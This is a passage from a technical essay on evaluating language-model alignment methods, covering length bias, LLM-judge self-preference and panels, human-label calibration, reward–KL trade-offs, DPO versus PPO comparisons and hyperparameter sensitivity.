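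In other tasks, brevity is part of the quality. For example, Lee and colleagues instruct the model in their summarisation task to "state the main point of the post briefly and clearly". A summariser that learns to write shorter summaries has improved, and the length-controlled win rate would hide some of that improvement.

If users care about both content and brevity, researchers should treat brevity as an objective and plot it on its own axis. Suppose one method has a helpfulness score of 5.0 with 300-word answers and another has 4.6 with 150-word answers. Neither dominates the other, and a raw win rate would combine these differences into one number that depends on the judge's preference for length. A plot of helpfulness against average length lets readers decide whether 0.4 points of helpfulness justify 150 extra words.

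### Length in Pareto plots

Reward-model scores have the same problem, so length can also distort a Pareto front. Lee and colleagues' humour classifier rewards brief, casual replies. They also describe the objectives in MAESTRO's prompt, asking for a "thorough, professional, fact-rich response with details" for helpfulness and telling the model to "keep it brief and casual" for humour. Both the classifier and the prompt therefore encourage shorter answers as the weight on humour rises, so the humour–helpfulness front partly reflects differences in length.

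An invented example shows how this could affect a comparison. Suppose a policy changes only the length of its answers, and its scores depend only on length:

| Length | Humour | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 3 | 1 |
| 60 words | 2 | 2 |
| 100 words | 1 | 3 |

The first method's three points form a front with a hypervolume of 6, measured from (0, 0). A second method that always writes 60 words has a hypervolume of 4. The first method appears to cover humour and helpfulness much better, but it has only learned to vary the length of its responses. Some users would still value that ability.

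In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) offer a way to remove the effect of length from reward scores without retraining. They treat each score as the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length with local regression, which gives nearby points more weight. They then subtract the curve's value at each response's length from its score. This raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

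Suppose the curve is at 2.0 for 100-word responses and 3.0 for 200-word responses. One method scores 3.2 with 200 words and another scores 2.5 with 100 words, so the first leads by 0.7 before the correction. Subtracting the curve's value at each length leaves 0.2 and 0.5, so the second then leads by 0.3.

Huang and colleagues assume that, on average, true quality does not depend on length. If 200-word responses are actually better by 0.6, only 0.4 of the difference between the two lengths is bias. Subtracting 0.4 from the first method's score leaves 2.8, which is 0.3 above the second method's score. The ranking depends on how much of the curve is bias. Reward scores alone are not enough to determine this, but human ratings of short and long responses to the same prompts would help.

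### Checks for length effects

Most of the useful checks require only the responses and verdicts that researchers already have:

1. Report the average length for every method at every operating point, and the share of prompts on which each method wrote the longer response.
2. Give the raw and length-controlled win rates side by side.
3. Divide the prompts into groups by length difference, and report the win rate and number of prompts in each group. For reward scores, use length buckets as Singhal and colleagues did.
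4. Repeat the comparison on pairs of responses whose lengths differ by less than 10 per cent.
5. Add a baseline that changes only length, such as the starting model with an instruction to write a certain number of words.

The fourth check can leave few prompts. If the responses to a fifth of AlpacaEval's prompts are closely matched in length, the margin of error is about 7.7 points. Those prompts may also be unusual, because a long-winded method is most likely to match a brief one on simple questions. Asking every method for the same length beforehand avoids this selection, but it tests the methods under an instruction that users may not give.

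The baseline in the fifth check is especially useful for evaluating a Pareto front. If the starting model covers much of the same front when researchers vary only the requested length, the trained method has added little in that region. Where the trained method scores higher than this baseline on both objectives at the same length, the improvement is not due to length.

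## Testing whether a result depends on the judge

Correcting for length leaves a judge's other biases in place. The most direct way to test for them is to have a different judge evaluate the same responses. If the ranking of the methods changes, the original result depended on the judge. If the ranking stays the same, the result is more secure, though less so if the two judges share the same biases.

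### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared LLM judges with people on 4,000 battles from Arena-140K, the collection of votes that Shan and colleagues used. In each battle, a user had picked one of two models' responses. The sample covered nine models in 33 pairings. Five judges from three providers compared each pair of responses in both orders. If a judge's two verdicts conflicted, the comparison counted as a tie. Han and Kim registered their hypotheses and analysis code before collecting these verdicts, which left them less room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

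They measured agreement in two ways. Cohen's kappa compares individual verdicts:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of battles on which the judge and the voter agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kendall's τ compares two rankings. It is the share of pairs of models that they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine models make 36 pairs, so a judge that reverses six of them has a τ of (30 − 6)/36 = 0.67.

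| Judge | Provider | κ with human votes | Pairs reversed, out of 36 | τ with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.30 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.27 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.22 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.20 | 6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.05 | 15 | 0.17 |

Han and Kim had predicted that judges would often disagree with individual voters but still rank the models much as people do, with a median τ above 0.8. The median κ was 0.22, as low as they expected, but the median τ was only 0.67.

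The κ values understate how well the judges agreed with voters. The sample contained only battles in which the voter picked a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. A judge that declared as many ties as Sonnet but otherwise matched every vote would have a κ of about 0.77. When Sonnet picked a winner, it agreed with the voter roughly 64 per cent of the time.

The two larger Anthropic models also agreed less with voters than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do, but did not test this. The human ranking records which answers Arena users liked in 2025, and those were not always the better ones.

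### What a second judge adds

Researchers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this practice on the 23 pairings in which human votes significantly favoured one model, using the three small judges, one from each provider. In the table below, precision is the share of significant conclusions that match the human one, and coverage is the share of the 23 pairings that get a conclusion.

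| Source of the conclusion | Correct conclusions | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Flash-Lite | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Luna | 7 of 14 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 22 of 23 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 35% |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 35% |

Requiring two judges to agree raised average precision from 0.80 to 0.90, and the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Adding a second judge removed six of Luna's seven wrong conclusions and kept all seven correct ones. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other didn't improve precision, because their only wrong conclusion was the same one.

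For a researcher who started with Haiku, adding Luna would have reduced correct conclusions from 22 to seven. Without human labels, the researcher could not have known which judge was wrong.

The gain of 0.10 depends on one judge and 23 pairings. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim cannot tell whether the model or this setting caused its poor agreement. They had also planned to use a sixth judge, an open-weight model that would have been the fourth small one. They dropped it after seeing the results for the three Anthropic judges. Their reason was logistical (they did not open another hosting account), but this still departed from the registered plan. If the missing judge had performed like Haiku, the average gain would have been about 0.07.

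Han and Kim list other limits. Each battle had a single human vote, the judging prompt was in English although more than a third of the battles were in another language, and they did not test whether larger models from different providers would lead to the same conclusions.

### Why more verdicts do not remove a bias

Han and Kim next asked how many verdicts a judge needs to pick the same winner as human voters. They took the 23 pairings in which one model had at least 60 per cent of the human votes, then drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles from each. They counted a pairing as converged at the smallest sample size where at least 95 per cent of samples gave the same winner as the human votes.

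| Source of verdicts | Converged at 25 | At 50 | At 100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Opus | 14 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Luna | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite usually needed fewer verdicts than people did, because one judge is more consistent across many battles than many different voters are. For a quarter or more of the pairings, the other three judges never converged, because their win rates were either on the wrong side of 50 per cent or too close to it.

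A win rate measured with a judge is the human win rate plus the judge's bias plus sampling noise, and collecting more verdicts reduces only the noise. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer model X to model Y, but a judge would pick X in only 47 per cent of an unlimited number of comparisons. The chance that a sample of verdicts puts X ahead is about 38 per cent with 25 verdicts, 27 per cent with 100 and 3 per cent with 1,000, so a larger sample makes the wrong result more likely. A confidence interval does not account for the judge's bias because it reflects only sampling noise.

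If the judge would pick X in 52 per cent of comparisons, enough verdicts would identify X as the winner. Some of the pairings that never converged may be similarly close.

### Judges that favour related models

Many LLM judges favour their own responses, which is called self-preference. Arena, the company that runs the voting site, reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (September 2026) that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than people do. For example, if voters chose a model's responses in 40 per cent of battles, the model itself would choose them in 68 per cent.

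Han and Kim report that twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026 in that analysis, and that most of them also favoured other models from their own provider. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed in only 60.6 per cent of cases. The judges were not necessarily wrong in the other cases. If 40 per cent of users would prefer the other response, a judge that always identified the majority's choice would still match only 60 per cent of votes.

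Self-preference is easy to confuse with good judgement. Han and Kim calculated how much more each judge favoured each provider's models than voters did, shown here in percentage points of win rate:

| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Sonnet | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Haiku | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
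| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Flash-Lite, a Google model, strongly favoured Google's models, yet its ranking was as close to the human one as any judge's, because voters also put Google's and OpenAI's models in the top four places and Anthropic's in the bottom three. Flash-Lite and Haiku mostly exaggerated differences that also appear in the human votes, as any judge would if its verdicts were less noisy than individual votes. Lower noise does not explain the results for Opus, Sonnet and Luna, which favoured Anthropic's models against the human ranking. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, for example, while Opus and Sonnet ranked it fourth.

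Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that a common measure of judges' preference for their own model family correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the models being judged. They corrected for quality by holding the judged family fixed and comparing judges. For example, they tested whether a Llama judge favours Llama's responses more than other judges do. Across 9,312 judgements by four families of open models, every family favoured its own responses, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

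Han and Kim's figures allow a rough version of the same comparison. Anthropic's three judges favoured its models by 2 points on average, but the other two judges favoured them by 7. Google's judge favoured Google's models by 11 points more than the other judges did, and OpenAI's judge favoured OpenAI's models by 13 points less. Five judges are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result supports Han and Kim's view that provider identity alone does not explain the preferences. Excluding judges from the same provider is a sensible precaution, but it would not have caught Luna's preference for Anthropic's models.

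Other studies disagree on the size of the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that gets a question wrong may also choose a wrong answer as judge, whoever wrote it. After they allowed for this, only 51 per cent of earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or no self-preference in four models when instructions were checkable. But a stronger judge is not a dependable remedy, since Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found across 20 models that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

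Alignment papers usually compare methods that start from the same model, so a judge's preference for that model's family helps every method about equally. This protection is weaker if one method has moved the model's style closer to the judge's own. Awuni and colleagues found that judges' family preference was closely related to the probability the judge assigned to the text, so such a change in style could affect the comparison.

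### When the judge also supplied the training preferences

Developers often use an LLM instead of people to label preference pairs. If the same LLM later judges the policies trained on those labels, the win rate has the same weakness as scores from a reward model used in training, because the policies have adapted to that judge.

Suppose method A learns from one LLM's labels and method B learns from human labels. A improves true quality by 0.3 in log-odds and gains another 0.4 from features that only that LLM scores highly. B improves true quality by 0.5. As a judge, that LLM would choose A over B in 55 per cent of comparisons, while a judge that responded only to quality would choose A in 45 per cent.

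The problem can remain even when every method trains on the same labels, because a method that fits those labels more closely also picks up more of the labeller's peculiarities. A judge from the labeller's model family may share them. Papers should name the model that labelled the training data and include at least one judge from a different family.

### When a second judge changes nothing

Some results change little when a different model is the judge. Pan and colleagues, who adjusted a model's activations to make its answers emphasise chosen values, had all their methods judged by DeepSeek and then by GPT-4o. The main method scored 15.42 points with DeepSeek and 15.25 with GPT-4o. The main comparison also showed an improvement with GPT-5-mini as judge. GPT-4o and DeepSeek often disagreed about individual pairs of answers, with a κ of only 0.39, but these disagreements largely cancelled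 out over hundreds of comparisons.

Several features of this experiment made agreement likely. The judges answered a narrow question about the emphasis on one named value, whereas Han and Kim's judges had to decide which response better served the user, so each judge had to choose how to weigh the qualities. The correction also added eight points in the main results, far more than the difference of less than 0.2 between the two judges' scores for the corrected method. The answers came from a Llama model, so neither judge was scoring its own model family.

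By contrast, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, asked 678 marketing professionals to compare creative ideas from 16 models without giving them criteria for creativity. The top model would beat the bottom one in only about 61 per cent of comparisons. Rankings from three LLM-judge setups correlated weakly and inconsistently with the human ranking.

The judges may not be the only reason for that. If the 16 models were evenly spaced, each would beat the next in about 50.8 per cent of comparisons. Distinguishing that win rate from 50 per cent would take about 17,000 comparisons for a single pair of neighbouring models, and Bhat and colleagues collected 11,012 across all the models. Another group of professionals might also have produced a different order.

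Human rankings can be fragile even with far more votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM Research changed the top model in an Arena ranking by removing two of 57,477 votes. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would rarely have this effect, but the example shows that the gap between neighbouring models may be very small.

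The size of the lead is therefore the first thing to check. Subtracting a bias of 7 points, about the average family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, would turn a 53 per cent win rate into a losing 46 per cent, but would still leave a 65 per cent win rate at 58 per cent.

### Judge panels

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. In Han and Kim's study, the majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.78 with the human ranking. Haiku and Flash-Lite each did better alone, at 0.89. But single judges averaged 0.66, so a researcher who didn't know which judges were good would have done better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

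A panel works best when its members make different mistakes. If K judges are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them removes as much noise as

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 1.8. Han and Kim cite a 2026 paper by Kohli in which errors on a language-understanding task were strongly correlated and the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

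Han and Kim's data may show the same problem. When all three small judges picked a winner, they all disagreed with the voter in 15.8 per cent of battles. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened in only 3.5 per cent. Unusual voters could also cause this, since three competent judges would all disagree with someone who preferred the worse answer. Han and Kim think such voters explain a substantial part of it, because the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion when the battles in each pairing were taken together.

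The result can also depend on which models are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's composition changed 18.5 per cent of pairwise outcomes, compared with a panel balanced across model families. A five-judge panel with three models from one provider and one from each of two others is not balanced.

### Giving some judges more weight

Weighting could improve on a simple majority if it reduced the influence of poor judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

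$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)}}$$

Each model has a score s, and each judge has a value γ that measures how sharply it distinguishes between models. If two models' scores differ by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the better model 88 per cent of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.5 prefers it 62 per cent of the time. The method estimates the scores and the γ values together from the verdicts, without human labels.

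In simulations where judges differed in this way, 95 per cent intervals from the new model contained the true score about 95 per cent of the time. Intervals from the ordinary model contained it less often, and more data made this worse because the intervals narrowed while the estimates stayed biased. Xu, Tan and colleagues also report that the new model agreed better with human preferences on several public benchmarks.

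If every judge compares every pair of models equally often, weighting should make little difference to the order once there are enough verdicts. Under this formula, the better model wins most comparisons with every judge, so an unweighted ranking eventually gets the order right too. Weighting mainly gives more accurate intervals and a reliable ranking from fewer verdicts.

A larger problem is that γ cannot represent favouritism. It measures how closely a judge follows the panel's ranking, and Xu, Tan and colleagues warn that it does not measure correctness. In Han and Kim's data, three of the five judges favoured Anthropic's models more than voters did. A method that learns its weights from the judges alone could give those three more influence and give less to Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two judges closest to the voters. *Play Favorites* (2025) addresses favouritism more directly with a regression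 that separates self-preference from general differences between judges. It found both self-preference and family preference in data that include expert ratings of nine models' responses to almost 600 prompts.

### Choosing and calibrating the judges

Only human labels can show which judge is right about what people prefer, and a modest number can reveal a poor judge. By a rough calculation from Han and Kim's figures, Flash-Lite agreed with voters on about 70 per cent of the battles in which it picked a winner, and Luna on about 54 per cent. With 200 labelled comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, so that many labels can distinguish Flash-Lite from Luna but not from Sonnet, at 64 per cent.

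Researchers can also use the labels to correct a judge's win rate. Suppose a judge gives a method a win rate of 58 per cent on 2,000 prompts. People have also labelled 200 of those prompts, and on these the method's win rate is 59 per cent according to the judge and 52 per cent according to people. Subtracting the seven-point difference from the original 58 per cent gives a corrected win rate of 51 per cent.

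This simple correction removes the bias but can be very noisy. If the judge agrees with 70 per cent of the human labels, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about eight points, compared with seven for the 200 human labels alone. The simple correction is more precise than the human labels alone only when agreement exceeds 75 per cent. More refined corrections do better, but Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. With agreement as low as 70 per cent, the labels are more useful for choosing judges than for adjusting their results.

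The whole test can follow six steps:

1. Before seeing any results, write down the judges' exact versions, prompts, reasoning settings and rule for ties.
2. Choose judges from at least three providers, and avoid families that produced the responses or the training preferences.
3. Collect a few hundred human labels on pairs of responses from the methods under comparison, separately for each objective.
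4. Report each judge's agreement with those labels, and exclude a judge only under a rule fixed in advance.
5. Have every remaining judge compare the same responses in both orders.
6. Report each judge's win rate and interval separately, then add the panel's result if there is one.

The first step matters because reporting only the result from the most favourable of several judges inflates it, as reporting only the best of several checkpoints does. If two methods are equally good and five judges have independent biases with a standard deviation of three points, the judge most favourable to the new method will put it about 3.5 points ahead on average.

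Judges may use their scales differently even when they agree about a method's effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses two judges from different families to measure how much fine-tuning increases harmful behaviour. It calculates the change for each judge separately, then averages the two changes. If one judge rates 10 per cent of responses as harmful before fine-tuning and 30 per cent after, and a stricter judge rates 20 per cent and then 40 per cent as harmful, both have found an increase of 20 points. Averaging the raw scores first is riskier, especially if one judge fails to score some responses.

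Extra judges cost little. Han and Kim spent about 157 dollars on roughly 60,000 verdicts, about a quarter of a cent each. Researchers who can afford only a few hundred human labels should use some on a random sample to measure each judge's overall agreement with humans, and the rest on comparisons where the judges disagree about which method is better.

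## Comparing methods at matched operating points

Even a judge who shares the users' priorities can prefer one policy to another from the same method. In the running example, method A offers one policy at (5, 5) and another at (6, 2). A judge who puts 0.8 of the weight on the first objective scores them 5.0 and 5.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this judge prefers the policy at (6, 2) with probability σ(0.2), or 55 per cent. With equal weights, the scores are 5 and 4, and the probability is σ(−1), or 27 per cent.

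Suppose a paper presents a new method that is really method A with one default setting changed, so anyone could obtain the same policy by changing that setting in A. The paper reports one policy for each method, (6, 2) for the new one and (5, 5) for A. If the new policy has a win rate of 55 per cent on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the margin of error is 3.4 points, so the new method looks significantly better. Sweeping the setting in both methods would expose the mistake, because their fronts would coincide.

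A worse method can win in the same way. Suppose the new method always scores 0.3 lower than A on both objectives, which puts its lopsided policy at (5.7, 1.7). A judge who puts 0.9 of the weight on the first objective would still prefer that policy to A's policy at (5, 5) in 57 per cent of comparisons. With only one operating point per method, readers cannot tell whether a new method has a better front or has moved along the same one.

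### Matching on one objective

One remedy is to set a minimum for one objective, find each method's best policy that meets it, and compare those policies on the other objective. For methods A and B, the result depends on the minimum:

| Minimum second score | A's best first score | B's best first score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | None | 1 |

Reporting only one row is as selective as reporting only one policy, so researchers should choose several minimums before they see the results. One row is enough if the minimum is an external requirement, such as a safety level that every deployed model must reach.

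Matching also makes a win rate less dependent on the judge's implicit weights. If two policies are equally harmless and one is a unit more helpful, a judge who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.5 prefers the more helpful policy 62 per cent of the time. A judge who gives it a weight of 0.8 does so 69 per cent of the time, so both judges favour the same policy by different margins. Matching has this effect only if the judge and the scorer used for matching use roughly the same definition of harmlessness.

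A sweep of eleven preference vectors may not contain two policies with the same harmlessness. If a method takes the preference in its prompt, researchers can add points by prompting with intermediate preferences, without further training. MORLHF requires another training run for each extra point.

### Reward against KL divergence

With a single reward, the trade-off is between raising the reward and staying close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model's rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The exact solution of the RLHF formula then raises the average reward by 1/β, at a KL divergence of 1/(2β²):

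| β | Gain in reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 |

Halving β doubles the gain with the same algorithm. On a plot of reward against KL divergence, all three policies lie on one curve, where the gain is the square root of twice the divergence. To compare two algorithms, researchers should plot this curve for each and read off the rewards at the same few divergences, chosen in advance from the range that both algorithms reach.

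Giving every method the same KL coefficient β does not match their operating points. Lee and colleagues used β = 0.2 for all their PPO-based methods, but they point out that the same coefficient can restrain a single shared model more than an expert trained on one objective. The expert's reward has a weight of 1, while each of two rewards has an average weight of 0.5 in a shared model trained on evenly distributed preference vectors. If the shared model ignored the requested preference, β would have to fall to 0.1 for each reward to have the same weight relative to the KL penalty as it does for the expert. This correction is only approximate for a model that responds to the preference.

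Training for the same number of steps does not match operating points either. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) plotted AlpacaEval win rates for DPO checkpoints from many settings against the probability each checkpoint assigned to the preferred responses. As training lowered this probability, the win rate rose and then fell. At a fixed number of steps, a method that learns quickly may already be past its peak while a slower one is still improving.

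Response length complicates matching because researchers usually add up the KL divergence over all the tokens in a response. If two policies differ from the starting model equally at every token, the one that writes twice as much has twice the divergence. Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO with LN-DPO, its length-adjusted version, and with SimPO, which also adjusts for length but leaves the starting model out of its training loss. These are the results at each method's best settings, relative to DPO, with an approximate figure per token added:

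| Method | Response length | KL divergence | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-DPO | −15.9% | −26.0% | −12% |
| SimPO | −22.9% | −20.7% | +3% |

SimPO's lower divergence seems to come entirely from its shorter responses. Neither version of the measure is wrong, but papers should state which one they use and give the average response length.

### DPO against PPO

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO contains a well-known comparison of this kind. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the preference pairs and also supplied the final scores, so the true reward was known. The experiment had 22 training runs, which varied how far each method could move from the starting model:

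| Method | Setting varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Target KL divergence | 3, 6, 9, 12 |
| DPO | β | 0.05, 0.1, 1, 5 |
| Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of rejected responses | Weight on that term | 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred responses | Random seed | – |

The researchers measured reward and KL divergence after every 100 training steps, so each run gave several points. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, and they write that its trade-off "strictly dominates PPO". DPO even beat versions of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

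Those versions of PPO used the true reward, so errors in a reward model cannot explain why they did worse than DPO. DPO and PPO also have the same optimal solution, so with perfect training their points would lie on one curve. The gap therefore measures how well these implementations optimised the objective, and a better PPO implementation might close it. Rafailov and colleagues did work on the PPO baseline, trying both an off-the-shelf implementation and their own version with normalised rewards and extra tuning. The comparison covers only one task and a small model.

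Their other experiments used win rates and treated the methods less evenly. On summarisation, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of zero, which removes the randomness from choosing words, DPO won about 61 per cent of comparisons and PPO won 57 per cent. Zero was PPO's best temperature. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned DPO's β, so they may have underestimated DPO's performance.

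In a sample of 272, people preferred DPO's summaries over those from PPO 58 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 compared the same two policies, DPO won 54 per cent of the time if the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, but only 47 per cent if it did not. The researchers used the first prompt for their main results because GPT-4's judgments with it generally matched people's more closely.

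The dialogue experiment had no well-tuned PPO policy. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a model trained with PPO, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they sampled 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better. That is a good result for a method that samples only one response, but it shows little about how well a carefully tuned PPO policy would have done.

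Later comparisons did not confirm a general advantage for DPO. Ahrabian and colleagues summarise two broad studies from 2024, led by Hamish Ivison and Shusheng Xu. With the same training data, PPO and DPO performed similarly, though PPO scored about 1 per cent higher on average across benchmarks. With a gold reward model, PPO's advantage could reach about 10 per cent.

### Adjusting reward win rates for KL divergence

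Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, found a different ranking on the reward–KL plot. An online version of DPO, which trains on fresh responses labelled by a reward model, reached higher rewards than PPO but with greater KL divergence. Their own method, P3O, updates the policy using the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. On summarisation, online DPO's divergence was 25 per cent higher than P3O's at the same reward.

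These results do not directly contradict the film-review experiment, because the version of DPO, the tasks and the models were different. But they show that an advantage in one reward–KL plot is specific to the implementations and settings that produced it.

Wu and colleagues also used both the training reward model and GPT-4 to compare the methods' responses to questions from the HH dataset. Online DPO won 49.5 per cent of comparisons with P3O according to the reward model but only 45.4 per cent according to GPT-4. DPO also had a considerably higher KL divergence than P3O. Wu and colleagues conclude that reward win rates need adjusting for KL divergence before they agree with GPT-4's, but they give no formula for this.

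The explanation is plausible, since a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. But the evidence from this pair is weak, because each point in their HH plots is based on only 280 prompts. At that sample size, a win rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about six points.

The researchers probably made the problem worse by using the checkpoint with the highest reward for each method, which tends to have moved far from the starting model. Choosing checkpoints with the same KL divergence from that model would be better than adjusting the win rates afterwards. They could then ask GPT-4 to compare the policies at low, medium and high divergence.

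The HH plots also show that a claim of dominance can involve a choice between variants. P3O has two versions, which limit the size of each update in different ways. Wu and colleagues report that the first version's front strictly dominates PPO's, and that the second version's front strictly dominates online DPO's. These results do not establish that either version dominates both PPO and online DPO. Wu and colleagues used the second version for all the head-to-head comparisons, which is fairer.

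### Best settings and typical settings

Researchers in this field often search many settings for their own method and compare the best result with a baseline at its default settings. Ahrabian and colleagues criticise this practice and instead ran a grid search for DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO, training Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, on safety and helpfulness data.

At their best settings, the three methods had average reward-model scores within about 0.05 points of each other. SimPO won 51.1 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 47.5 per cent. The researchers repeated the comparison using each method's 75th-percentile setting, which scores higher than three quarters of the settings in its grid. DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3 per cent. Many of DPO's settings failed to improve on the starting model, while SimPO and LN-DPO had higher average scores across their grids.

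Besides the learning rate (the size of each training update) and the number of passes through the data, the grids covered five values of β for DPO, six for LN-DPO, and 24 combinations of SimPO's two settings. The larger grid gave SimPO more chances of a lucky best result, so the comparison at the peak slightly favours it. The typical result does not have this bias, but it depends on the range of settings that the researchers chose. For example, adding values of β that work badly to DPO's grid would lower its average without changing the method.

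Someone who can afford only a few runs needs to know how good the best of those runs is likely to be. If N settings have scores v₁ to v_N, sorted from lowest to highest, the expected best of k settings chosen at random is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} v_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

In this invented example, method X scores 70 at one of its ten settings and 50 at the other nine, while method Y scores 65 at all ten:

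| Settings tried | Expected best for X | Expected best for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 65 |
| 3 | 56 | 65 |
| 8 | 66 | 65 |
| 10 | 70 | 65 |

A paper that reports only the best settings would rank X first by five points, but a user has to try at least eight settings before X becomes the better choice. Plotting the expected best result against the number of settings tried requires no training beyond the original grid search.

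### How far settings can move a result

Tuning can have a larger effect than the training method. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. They measured chat quality partly with Elo ratings, in which a gap in points corresponds to a probability of winning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 combinations were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5 per cent of comparisons between them. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3 per cent. The worst combinations made the model worse than before DPO.

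A new method that is no better than well-tuned DPO could therefore appear to beat DPO by a wide margin if the baseline were poorly tuned. Mahadik and colleagues trained only one seed for each combination, so some of the range is luck. But if all 16 combinations were equally good, the standard deviation across seeds would have to be about 84 Elo points, nearly half of DPO's gain, to produce a range of 295.

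Copying a baseline's settings from its original paper does not solve the problem, because good settings often fail to transfer. Mahadik and colleagues tested nine combinations on two preference datasets and measured how much a model lost when it used the setting chosen on the other dataset. On their scale, 0 is the best of the nine and 1 is the worst. They also measured how well scores about 30 per cent of the way through training predicted the final ranking:

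| Model size (billions of parameters) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from using the other dataset's setting | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation between early and final scores | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on the first dataset was the worst on the second. Settings also transferred poorly between model sizes. The best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion.

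Early scores can reduce the training needed for tuning. Training nine settings for 30 per cent of a full run, then finishing only the best three, takes the equivalent of 4.8 full runs instead of nine. At 4 billion parameters, the early scores identified the best final setting, but the correlation between early and final scores was lower at 14 billion, so researchers should be more cautious with larger models. Stopping early could also disadvantage a method that learns slowly, so researchers should check the correlation for each method on a few complete runs.

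Validation loss, the training loss computed on held-out preference pairs, was a poor way to choose a setting. On chat benchmarks, choosing the setting with the lowest loss gave an average of 0.62 on the same scale, worse than halfway between the best and worst settings. At 0.6 billion parameters, this method selected the worst setting.

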